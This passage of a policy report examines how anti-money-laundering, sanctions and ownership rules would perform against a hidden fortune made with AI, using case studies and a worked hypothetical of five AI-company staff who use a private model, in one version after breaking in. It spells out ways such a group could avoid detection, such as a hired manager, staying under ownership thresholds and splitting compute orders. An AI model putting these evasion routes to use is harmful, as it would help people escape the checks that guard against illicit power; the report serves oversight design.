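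OFAC had already listed several A7 companies in August 2025, so the $17 billion includes more than ten months of business after those first listings. In July 2026, Senator Bennet's office was still urging officials to identify the remaining people and shell companies (*A7 Investigation Letter*, 2026). FinCEN allowed 30 days for comments on the proposed ban and had apparently not finalized it by early December.

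FinCEN can move faster by skipping the proposed rule, as it did on 6 November 2026 when it ordered U.S. financial institutions to cut off MEXC Global, a cryptocurrency exchange incorporated in the Seychelles. MEXC had handled at least $16 billion in transactions connected to sanctions evasion and cybercrime over five years, according to Treasury findings in *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026). The ban was due to start on 10 December, but Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026) reports a 30-day postponement. That gives MEXC's customers about nine weeks from the order to take their business elsewhere, whereas an OFAC freeze would give them no time.

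Networks also come back under new names. In October 2025, FinCEN barred Huione Group, a Cambodian firm that laundered money from hacks and investment scams, from the US financial system. In June 2026, FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay and any other successor because Huione was trying to get around it.

This power matters to an AI fortune mainly if the owners depend on a foreign exchange or payment network. Owners who had cashed out through MEXC would need another route to American banks after 9 January. The order would not reveal who they were, although it might prompt a bank to look again at customers who had received money from the exchange. It would not affect an account that an American company holds at an American bank.

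### The hunt for Russian fortunes since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments searched for wealthy Russians' assets on a scale that no search for hidden wealth made with AI is likely to match soon. They knew whom they were looking for, had wide political support, and shared information through a joint task force, REPO (Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs). By March 2023 its members had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. They also immobilised roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which were easy to find because the bank held them openly.

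Nobody has a reliable figure for what the search missed. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2018) estimates that rich Russians' offshore wealth was equal to about 75% of Russia's national income in 2015, or several hundred billion dollars. Most of its owners were never under sanctions, so the gap between that sum and $58 billion does not show how much the search missed. Heritage Trust is more direct evidence, because $1.3 billion went unfrozen for four years even though the trust was in the United States and belonged to a man OFAC had listed by name. Iran has been under sanctions for decades, yet *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that FinCEN identified nearly $15 billion of activity between January 2025 and August 2026 with potential links to Iranian shadow banking.

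Linking an asset to its owner can take years, even when everyone can see the asset. In 2022, Fiji seized the *Amadea*, a yacht worth about $300 million, at the request of US officials, who believed Kerimov owned it. Another Russian businessman said the yacht was his, and a New York judge rejected his claim only in March 2025.

The US Justice Department set up a unit called Task Force KleptoCapture in March 2022. In its first two years the unit charged more than 70 people and seized, restrained or won forfeiture judgments against nearly $700 million in assets. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it, along with the department's programme for recovering the assets of corrupt foreign officials, and redirected their work to drug cartels and international gangs. The unit's prosecutors had spent three years learning to connect companies, trusts and yachts to people who denied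 owning them, and an investigation of a hidden AI fortune would need the same skills.

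## How these laws have performed against large hidden fortunes

Most researchers who have tried to measure the effects of anti-money-laundering law conclude that it takes very little money from criminals. How often it exposes a fortune's owners is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

### How much criminal money governments take

The best-known estimate, also one of the harshest, comes from Pol (2020), who asks in the subtitle of *Anti-money laundering* whether it is the world's least effective policy experiment. He divides the money that authorities recover by an estimate of what criminals make. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) puts the amount recovered at about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion, or 0.1%. Pol puts the cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion a year, over a hundred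 times what the authorities recover. He admits that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings cannot be definitive.

Official estimates of the share seized are somewhat higher but still very low. The UN's drugs and crime office calculated that criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that governments seized or froze much less than 1% of illicit money (UN News, 2011). *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), by the EU police agency Europol, surveyed national asset-recovery offices about what they had taken between 2010 and 2014, then scaled the answers up to the whole EU.

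| Estimate | Money taken per year | Criminal money per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol, worldwide | $3 billion | $3 trillion | 0.1% |
| UN News, worldwide, 2009 | No figure | $1.6 trillion laundered | Much less than 1% |
| Europol, assets frozen | €2.4 billion | €110 billion | 2.2% |
| Europol, assets finally confiscated | €1.2 billion | €110 billion | 1.1% |

The totals in the third column are little better than guesses. Europol warns that many such figures are "mythical numbers", and *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* finds no credible estimate of the amount laundered in any country or in the world. A later report on the EU, quoted in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, puts the yearly profits of nine criminal markets between €92 billion and €188 billion, so the same seizures, about €4 billion, could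 be 4.4% or 2.2% of those profits. But even if Pol's total were ten times too high, the authorities would still be taking only 1%.

Defenders can also say that this kind of ratio ignores deterrence. If a trafficker keeps banknotes in a warehouse because no bank will accept them, Pol's calculation counts that as a failure, although the law has made much of the money useless to him. Strong deterrence should have made laundering rarer or more expensive, but Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence of either. The data are too poor to rule out deterrence, but defenders have little evidence for it.

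They have better evidence that the records help investigators. Nazzari and Reuter accept this, though they think the system as a whole has failed. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, cites a study of suspicion reports filed in Italy between 2009 and 2021. One report in 16 added relevant information to an existing criminal case, and one in 99 led to a new investigation. The reports were thus about six times as likely to help with a known suspect as to reveal an unknown one, which fits the American tax investigators' experience.

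These percentages measure confiscation, not the chance of catching a group with a hidden AI fortune. They omit other kinds of friction, such as a bank learning an owner's name or holding up a payment, and they exclude lawful fortunes.

### FATF's 2026 review of the United States

On 1 December 2026 FATF (2026) published a new evaluation of the United States. The assessors had visited in March, after the Treasury first cut back the ownership register but before the final rule in August. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes their report at length. The assessors rated the country high or substantial on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness, and listed financial intelligence, asset recovery and sanctions among its strengths. They gave it the lowest grade on the other two measures, which cover ownership transparency and the supervision of lawyers, accountants, company-formation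 agents and similar firms outside the financial sector.

The transparency groups' warning that FATF might censure the United States has therefore come true, though the censure is mild. FATF has placed the country in "enhanced follow-up", the stricter of its two monitoring tracks, which is separate from its grey list. The US has three years to complete a list of actions that includes ending the exemption for US persons in the ownership register, but FATF can't compel it to do so.

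The assessors found that American authorities can identify a company's owners in a complex investigation, but that scattered information and slow access limit a "systematic and proactive approach". The authorities would need that approach to find a lawful fortune made with AI that nobody has complained about.

The nine good grades deserve some caution because, as Pol objects, FATF's measures of effectiveness do not assess whether crime has fallen. A Government Accountability Office report, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), similarly found that nobody knows how effective US agencies' joint work against illicit finance is, because the agencies do not collect or assess the information needed to tell. Still, by FATF's measures, the United States does far better than most countries. The Basel Institute on Governance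 (2025) calculates an average effectiveness score of 28% across the countries evaluated by 2024.

### Four cases

**1MDB** was a Malaysian state investment fund that Prime Minister Najib Razak set up in 2009. US prosecutors say that officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from it over about five years, and that Jho Low, a financier with no formal post at the fund, was central to the scheme. In 2009 the fund sent $700 million to an account at the private bank Coutts in Zurich, held by a company that prosecutors say Low controlled. Swiss regulators later found that Coutts staff had voiced doubts about the business. Goldman Sachs compliance staff refused more than once to accept Low as a private client, but the bank still raised $6.5 billion for the fund in 2012 and 2013, for about $600 million in fees. The scheme became public in early 2015, when journalists published material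 from internal files taken by a former employee of the fund's business partner. In July 2016 US prosecutors asked courts to confiscate more than $1 billion in assets, and in 2020 Goldman agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion.

**Danske Bank**, the largest bank in Denmark, had a small branch in Estonia that served thousands of foreign customers, many of them Russians or British shell companies with hidden owners. About €200 billion passed through their accounts between 2007 and 2015, and investigators hired by the bank considered a large part of it suspicious. Russia's central bank had warned about the branch in 2007. In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading business, told managers in Copenhagen that one of the British customers had filed false accounts with the UK's company registrar. Estonian inspectors found serious failings in 2014, and the bank then wound down the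 business with foreign customers, but the public learned the scale of that business only from newspapers in 2017 and the bank's inquiry in 2018. Danske pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States in December 2022 and forfeited about $2 billion.

**Jeffrey Epstein**'s case is the closest of the four to that of a small private fortune with a poorly explained source. He was a financier who earned much of his money in fees from a few billionaires and left an estate of roughly $600 million. JPMorgan kept him as a client from about 1998 until 2013, five years after he pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting a minor for prostitution. According to a lawsuit by the US Virgin Islands, bank staff noted in 2006 that he was withdrawing $40,000 to $80,000 in cash several times a month. Compliance staff repeatedly questioned the account, but Epstein introduced the bank to other rich people and was friendly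 with one of its most senior executives. Victims' lawsuits and a newspaper investigation in 2018 revived the criminal case, and federal agents arrested him in July 2019. After his death, the bank reported more than $1 billion of his past transactions to the Treasury. JPMorgan paid $290 million to victims and $75 million to settle with the Virgin Islands. It admitted no liability and has denied knowing about his crimes.

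The **TD Bank** case involved drug money and ordinary criminals, so it resembles an AI group less than the other cases do, but it shows how little a very large bank may monitor. The Regulatory Review recounts that TD pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges in October 2024, faced more than $3 billion in penalties and had to accept a cap on its assets. It had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions, although its anti-money-laundering programme was adequate on paper. Prosecutors described three networks that moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The leader of the largest gave bank staff more than $57,000 in gift cards. TD filed reports on his cash deposits, but over 500 of them did not name him as the depositor.

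| Case | An early warning | Decisive action | Gap | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1MDB | 2009, doubts at Coutts | 2016, US confiscation cases | 7 years | Leaked files and journalists |
| Danske Estonia | 2007, Russia's central bank | 2014, Estonian inspections | 7 years | A bank employee, inspectors and journalists |
| Epstein | 2006, cash withdrawals | 2019, federal arrest | 13 years | Victims and a newspaper |
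| TD Bank | 2018, very large cash deposits | 2022, the network leader's guilty plea | 4 years | Criminal investigators |

Even the shortest of these gaps is longer than a one- or two-year lead in AI.

### Why the warnings came to so little

Bank staff noticed something wrong in all four cases. At Goldman, Danske and JPMorgan, the business was worth a great deal to the bank, and people who wanted to keep it outranked those who had doubts. Fines have not obviously changed these incentives. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's review, notes that regulators have fined virtually every large American and West European bank over money laundering, and that the fines have, if anything, slightly raised the banks' share prices. Banks would very much want an AI trading firm with $80 million in yearly profits and no criminal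 record as a customer. A compliance officer who wanted to press the firm about who controls the model would have much less evidence than JPMorgan's staff had in 2008.

Reporting to the government does not guarantee action either. JPMorgan has said that it reported some of Epstein's transactions years before his arrest, and that nobody in government seems to have acted. Other reports arrive too late to help. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the bank admitted wilfully breaking the Bank Secrecy Act by failing to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. Akiva, in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, reports that Treasury investigators found the bank relied heavily on inquiries from law enforcement and warnings from other banks to learn which customers were suspicious. If the police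 are also relying on the bank to identify suspects, a customer whom neither suspects can escape notice for a long time.

These cases are weak evidence that leaks and journalists expose hidden fortunes while the official checks do not, because they are famous partly because journalists broke them. A bank report that leads to a quiet guilty plea gets much less attention, and the fortunes that nobody ever found are not among these cases.

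Some cases did begin with anti-money-laundering checks, including the one over Dennis Hastert's cash withdrawals. In 2007 banks reported odd payments that Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York, was making to shell companies. Investigators suspected corruption but found that he was paying for prostitutes, and he resigned within months. Spitzer could not prevent this even as a sitting governor, which suggests that the system can reach powerful people.

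A case in Singapore is a closer match to a small, rich group. In August 2023, police arrested ten foreigners, several of whom held multiple passports, and eventually seized or froze around S$3 billion in assets. Police said they found the group partly through banks' reports of suspicious activity and signs that customers had used forged papers to explain their wealth. IFC Review's *What Does Success Look Like In The Fight Against Financial Crime?* asks whether such a case is a success or a failure, given that the money had already entered several banks. The case did succeed in exposing the group, but slowly, about two years after police started looking in 2021.

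In the Hastert, Spitzer and Singapore cases, the banks had visible signs to report, such as cash, payments to shell companies, or suspect documents. A lawful AI fortune might involve none of these. Insiders and victims would then matter more, but a lawful fortune may have no victims, and a group that uses AI in place of staff has few insiders like the man who took the 1MDB files. The bank's own employees could still report suspicions, as Wilkinson did at Danske. Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2021), in *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers*, connect the failures at banks with the case for encouraging people like him, and US law now offers rewards to people who report serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. Encouraging such reports may be a more promising way to find a hidden AI fortune than adding another monitoring rule, provided that bank staff know what to look for.

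### When the owners are close to the government

All of these checks depend on an official deciding to act. In July 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that nearly $700 million had entered the personal bank accounts of Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak. Within the month he replaced the attorney general, whose office was taking part in the investigation, and dismissed the deputy prime minister, who had criticised his handling of the affair. The new attorney general cleared Najib in January 2016, accepting that the money was a gift from the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors charged Najib only after he lost the 2018 election, and a court convicted him in 2020.

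Meanwhile, foreign governments continued to pursue the 1MDB case. The stolen money had passed through American, Swiss and Singaporean banks, which gave authorities in those countries a reason to investigate and assets to seize. An American AI group with political allies in Washington would be in a stronger position than Najib was, because few other countries would have similar grounds to investigate, or assets to seize, if its money stayed in US banks.

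Well-connected people can also escape the consequences of a conviction. In 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. He served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, and the White House described the prosecution as part of the previous administration's war on cryptocurrency. Earlier that year, an Emirati firm had invested $2 billion in Binance using a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company. The timing does not prove that the pardon was given in exchange, and Binance's payment stood. But the pardon may well make bankers and investigators less willing to pursue someone equally rich.

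The opposite danger is that a government uses these powers against its critics. In August 2019 Russian investigators opened a money-laundering case against the anti-corruption foundation of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader, and froze its bank accounts. Democracies have overreached too. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa with lorries, and banks froze about 280 accounts without a court order. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably and that the financial measures had violated the protection against unreasonable searches. According to the U.S. Treasury, FATF has created a mechanism to stop governments from using its standards to pressure civil society groups.

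Civil-liberties critics point out that nearly everyone the system watches is innocent. Marginal Revolution argues that the laws make banks spy on their customers for the government, conflict with constitutional principles, and should be scrapped. A bank must report payments on mere suspicion, without the judge's permission that police need to read someone's letters, and the customer has no chance to correct the report. Banks also close the accounts of charities and other customers they consider risky, which can harm people who have done nothing wrong. George Pavlidis describes this problem in research covered by The Regulatory Review. If Pol's 0.1% is roughly right, the public gets very little in return for these burdens.

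Defenders reply that financial secrecy mostly benefits people with a lot of money to hide. Without bank records, prosecutors could hardly have connected 1MDB's money to the yacht, paintings and houses it bought, and much of what Malaysia has since recovered would be gone. They can add that the worst abuses come from governments that don't need FATF's help. Russia, for example, could have frozen Navalny's accounts on some other charge. And a group that gains power through hidden wealth might damage civil liberties more than bank reports do.

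Both arguments are strong, and they conflict more over hidden AI wealth than over ordinary crime. Investigators can justify searching for drug money by pointing to a crime. But to find a lawful fortune meant for gaining political power, they would have to examine people's money because of what the owners might do with it, and the same search would also turn up donors to an opposition party. It is probably safer to keep the banks' duties broad and put tighter controls on the officials who use the results, for instance by making them record a reason for every name they search and letting an outside auditor read the log. The log would protect the government's critics, and it would also make it riskier for an official who belonged to the group hiding the money to check whether anyone was investigating it.

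## One AI fortune followed through every check

This section gives the five colleagues' trading company a budget and a calendar to show which checks take effect before the owners have spent their money. All the figures are invented, and the rules are those of December 2026.

Five employees of an AI company each own 20% of a US holding company. A hired manager with no shares opens its accounts and signs its contracts. The company starts in January and uses a private AI model to make $20 million in its first six months, $80 million in the next six and $200 million in the six after that. Of this $300 million, $240 million comes from trading through a broker and $60 million from online work that clients pay for in stablecoins. Starting in month 19, the five spend $140 million on rented computing, $50 million on industrial land and $40 million on minority stakes in private companies, spread evenly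 over six months. The remaining $70 million covers taxes and running costs.

In the lawful version of the case, their contracts let them use the model for private projects, they trade only on public information, and they pay their taxes. In the unauthorised version, their employer had denied them access to the model and they broke in, so the profits are probably the proceeds of computer fraud.

### What each check produces

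In the table, R marks an entry that follows from a rule, E marks one based on published cases or figures, and J marks a judgement. "Delay" means how long a check holds up the group.

| Check | Question | Who learns the answer, and when | Delay | Lawful version | Unauthorised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Who owns 25% or more, and who manages the company? (R) | The bank, month 1: the manager's name (R) | One to three weeks (J) | Nothing (R) | Nothing (R) |
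| Brokerage account | The same (R) | The broker, month 1: the manager's name (R) | None beyond the bank's (J) | Nothing (R) | Nothing (R) |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Who is the customer? (R) | The exchange, month 1: the company, perhaps its owners (J) | A few days (J) | Nothing, or partial exposure (J) | Nothing, or partial exposure (J) |
| Sanctions screening | Is this name on a list? (R) | Each firm, at each new dealing (J) | Minutes (J) | Nothing (R) | Nothing (R) |
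| Suspicion reports | Is there a reasonable explanation for the payments? (R) | FinCEN, 30 to 60 days after the bank notices (R) | None, unless the bank holds a payment (R) | Probably nothing (J) | Little until someone complains, then useful records (E) |
| Federal ownership register | None (R) | Nobody (R) | None (R) | Nothing (R) | Nothing (R) |
| Company tax return | Who holds 20% or more of the votes? (R) | The tax authority, as late as month 22: all five names (R) | None (R) | Exposure to the tax authority only (R) | The same, until a court lets others see the return (R) |
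| Computing supplier | Who signs, and who pays? (J) | The supplier, month 19: the company and its manager (J) | Two to six weeks (J) | Nothing (J) | Nothing (J) |
| Land purchase | Who is the buyer? (J) | The seller and the land records: the company's name (J) | One to three months (J) | Nothing (J) | Nothing (J) |
| Stakes in private companies | Who is the investor? (J) | The founders and their lawyers, from month 19 (J) | A few weeks (J) | Possible exposure (J) | Possible exposure (J) |
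| Criminal inquiry and confiscation | Did the money come from a crime? (R) | Investigators and a court, months or years after a complaint (E) | None until a court acts (R) | Nothing (R) | Exposure and denial, probably late (E) |

In the lawful version, the checks delay the group by perhaps two months out of 24, because most of the waiting overlaps. The tax return is the only official record sure to name all five. It may not arrive until month 22, when they have already spent more than half of the purchase money. Even then, the tax authority has no particular reason to examine a profitable company that pays what it owes.

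The entry for suspicion reports is the least certain. The trading profits are easy to explain, but the many small stablecoin payments could trigger an alert. Even then, a report would probably name only the manager.

People outside the group are most likely to meet the five when the five buy the stakes, because founders usually want to know who their new shareholders are. But the founders also want the money and have no duty to report anything.

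The unauthorised version goes differently only if the employer notices. Suppose an audit of access logs at the end of month 18 reveals the break-in, and the employer gives the FBI five names. Investigators then have to trace the money, but the holding company has paid the five nothing so far, so it does not appear in their personal bank records, and its first tax return is not due for months. If investigators need five months to find the holding company and get a court order, the group will have used about $117 million of computing. A court can still confiscate the land and the shares, but it cannot recover the computing already used.

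### Changing one condition at a time

Of the five changes below, only foreign money and a much larger fortune could alter the lawful version. The other three matter once a crime gives investigators a reason to look.

**The full ownership register.** A truthful report would very probably name all five. In the lawful version, nobody would have a reason to search the database for them. In the unauthorised version, investigators could search for the five names and find the company the same day. If a court order followed within a month, the group would have used about $23 million of computing instead of $117 million. This $93 million difference depends on an honest report, because a false one would give prosecutors another charge but would not lead them to the money.

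**A foreign investor.** Suppose a foreign investor takes 30% of the holding company and each colleague's share falls to 14%. The bank must now name the investor, but still none of the five colleagues. If the investor is on the US sanctions list, the company cannot lawfully take the money, and a mistake can lead to a large fine, such as GVA Capital's $216 million. Even if the investor is not on the list, the investment creates the foreign interest required for the president to use emergency powers. Officials could then freeze assets in a lawful fortune if they could also show a threat from abroad.

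A Chinese majority owner would also complicate the group's access to computing. Since 19 November 2026, a licence requirement has applied to advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier might well turn the group away instead of applying for a licence. The rule probably wouldn't affect a 30% stake, because an investor of that size would not normally count as a parent.

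**A bank that asks about smaller owners.** If the bank asked for every owner with 10% or more, it would have all five names in month 1. It would normally also hold each owner's address, date of birth and Social Security number, the details that Troutman (2026) lists for owners under the existing rule. This information would still be in a private file. FinCEN can ask banks across the country about a named suspect, but a bank that receives such a request probably does not have to search the owners of its company customers. The names would matter more if the bank had ever filed a suspicion report on the company, because an FBI search of FinCEN's database for any of the five would then find it. One odd-looking stablecoin payment could prompt such a report, which would link the owners to the company as the register would have.

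If the group had $3 billion instead of $300 million, the bank's ownership tests and the exemption from the register would be the same. But the group would find it much harder to spend $2.3 billion unnoticed. With $400 million for stakes in other firms, it could buy 5% of a listed company worth $8 billion, and US securities law requires anyone who goes above 5% to disclose publicly who controls the shares. Rival traders and journalists would also want to know who was behind one of the most profitable firms in the market. The group would therefore probably be exposed with either sum, mostly for reasons unrelated to money laundering, though by then the owners might no longer need secrecy.

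If the group halves the time, earning the money in nine months and spending it in three, the first tax return could arrive ten months after the last purchase. In the unauthorised version, a five-month inquiry that began when the earning stopped would end after all $140 million of computing had run. Even with the full register and a court order within a month, the group would have used $47 million of it. The faster growth, averaging $33 million a month instead of $17 million, would also look more unusual to the bank, but an alert does not stop a payment.

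### Remedies at the bank and the register

Restoring the register has the most supporters, including FATF and the states suing in Oregon. FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections* quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association, who says the exemption has "significantly hindered" prosecutors in shell-company cases. It also quotes the Government Accountability Office's conclusion that an exemption this broad warrants action on the gaps it leaves.

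The cost would fall mainly on companies with nothing to hide. FinCEN estimated that small businesses would spend more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion complying with the original law in its first two years, according to the West Virginia Press Association's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*. Republican attorneys general also object that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states (Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026)). Finding hidden AI wealth could not justify that cost by itself. The case for the register rests mostly on catching drug money, fraud and tax evasion, and help in finding an AI group's money would be a side benefit.

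A lower ownership threshold at banks would take much less work. If a 10% threshold added one owner to a tenth of the roughly 5.46 million company accounts opened each year, and each owner took 15 minutes to check, the extra checks would take about 136,000 hours a year. But policy is moving the other way. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026) reports that when FinCEN dropped the repeat checks in February 2026, the American Bankers Association was urging it to reconsider how much ownership information banks must collect at all. A large enough group could also stay below any threshold, since eleven equal owners, for example, would hold about 9% each. A narrower rule might meet both objections by having banks ask for the full list of shareholders only when no one owns at least 25%. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed either change, and FinCEN's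 November proposal includes neither.

Extending anti-money-laundering rules to private funds and family offices would not affect this case, because the five trade their own money through an ordinary company. FinCEN's delayed rule would cover fund advisers, perhaps at a cost of more than $1 billion, but not single-family offices. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed adding them. Coverage would matter if the five bought their stakes through a venture fund, because the fund's adviser would then have to check who they were.

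FinCEN could also send banks an advisory on the warning signs of unexplained AI income. FinCEN and several other regulators issued a similar advisory in June 2026 about people without permission to work in the United States, according to WilmerHale. An AI version might describe a company with a handful of employees, very large profits, no visible customers and a manager who cannot say which model the company uses. A narrow description greatly reduces false alerts, as the base-rate example showed. If 10,000 companies fitted the description and each took two hours to review, the work would take banks 20,000 hours.

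The main objection to such an advisory is that banks might close the accounts of honest start-ups. A published list would also tell a careful group what to avoid. In the lawful version, a manager could truthfully say that the company trades using a private AI model, and the bank might accept that as a reasonable explanation. The bank would then know something important but have no duty to report it. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed an advisory of this kind.

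### Financial disclosure by AI company staff

The other checks trace money to its owners, but an AI company could start with the people who can use its unreleased models, since it knows who they are. Before getting access and once a year afterward, each person would declare every company they hold a stake in or have a say in, along with outside accounts and large outside income. Anyone who refused would lose access. US rules similarly require many employees of registered investment advisers to report their personal holdings and trades to their firm.

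In the lawful version, the employer would learn about the holding company in month 1, a year and a half before the purchases begin. It would understand the answer better than a bank could, because it knows what the model can do. The five would have broken no rule, but the employer could limit their use of the model, change their contracts or tell its board.

Disclosure works less well in the unauthorised version. A duty limited to people cleared for the restricted model would not cover the five, because the employer had not cleared them. If the duty covered them because they worked on another unreleased model, they could lie. The employer could dismiss them once it found out, but it would have no easy way to check their declarations while the federal register is nearly empty.

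If 5,000 people at the leading companies each spent four hours a year on the forms, the total would be 20,000 hours, a tiny fraction of what the register would take. Staff would reasonably object that their employer has no business knowing about their savings, and some might move to a company that didn't ask. A harder problem is that a chief executive could exempt himself from a duty that his own company enforces, so an outside auditor or regulator would have to receive senior managers' declarations.

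Forethought recommends that AI developers share information about how they use their computing power. This information might show that five people were running a model day and night, but not what they earned from it. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed personal financial disclosure for AI staff.

### Customer checks by computing providers

At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, $140 million pays for about 47 million chip-hours, or roughly 10,700 chips running continuously for six months. Any supplier would notice a customer of that size. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud providers can already monitor and control how much each customer uses, because they bill for it. But cloud providers have no general duty to find out who owns the customer.

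*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government create such a scheme, and credits Microsoft with proposing the idea earlier. It argues that leading AI models need so much computing that the companies supplying it are a good place to spot new risks early and to respond to a particular customer instead of a whole industry.

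In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report transactions in which a foreigner might train a large AI model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The draft would also cover resellers of cloud services, according to Lawfare. An investigator should confirm whether any of this took effect before relying on it.

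The proposal would have missed the five because their company is American, and because they may only want to run an existing model, whereas the reports concern training. A check that worked here would cover any customer spending more than, say, $10 million a year on running or training models, whatever its nationality. The supplier would have to ask for the names of everyone with a stake or a say in the company. It would then have the five names in month 19, before any of the computing had run, and could refuse service to a customer who would not answer. The government would learn the names only if the supplier also had to report them.

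Officials are already willing to regulate computing according to who owns the customer. The November chip rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is based, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Asking American customers who owns them would be a bigger step. Businesses would object to naming their investors to a cloud company that may also be a competitor. A group could stay under the spending limit by splitting its orders among several suppliers, unless the suppliers compared customer lists. The check would also miss anyone who owns their own chips, including the head of an AI company with its own data centres.

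### The remedies compared

The gains below are judgements based on this one case.

| Remedy | Cost | Main objection | Gain, lawful version | Gain, unauthorised version | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored register | Over 150 million hours in two years | Burden on honest small firms | Names on file, but no reason to look | About four months saved | The suing states, FATF, transparency groups |
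| 10% threshold at banks | About 136,000 hours a year | Banks already find the checks a burden | Names in the bank's file | Large only if the bank has filed a report | Unclear |
| Coverage of private funds and family offices | Perhaps over $1 billion | Burden on many different kinds of firm | None | None | FinCEN for funds; unclear for family offices |
| FinCEN advisory | About 20,000 hours | Banks may drop honest start-ups | A small chance of a report | A small chance of an earlier report | Unclear |
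| Staff financial disclosure | About 20,000 hours a year | Privacy, and leaders who exempt themselves | Employer learns in month 1 | Little, if the five lie | Unclear |
| Checks by computing providers | Moderate, for a few large suppliers | Business secrecy | Supplier learns in month 19 and can refuse | The same, if the answers are true | Microsoft and others; the Commerce Department for foreign customers |

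On these figures, staff disclosure is the best value against a lawful fortune, because it costs little and gives the names to someone who understands the model while the fortune is still small. Provider checks come later, but they can stop a purchase and would also catch a group whose members had left the AI company. The register is most useful after a crime has come to light, and it would make false staff declarations easier for investigators to detect. An advisory costs little enough to try without waiting for the other measures, though in this case it would probably only lead to a better-informed conversation between the bank and the hired manager.
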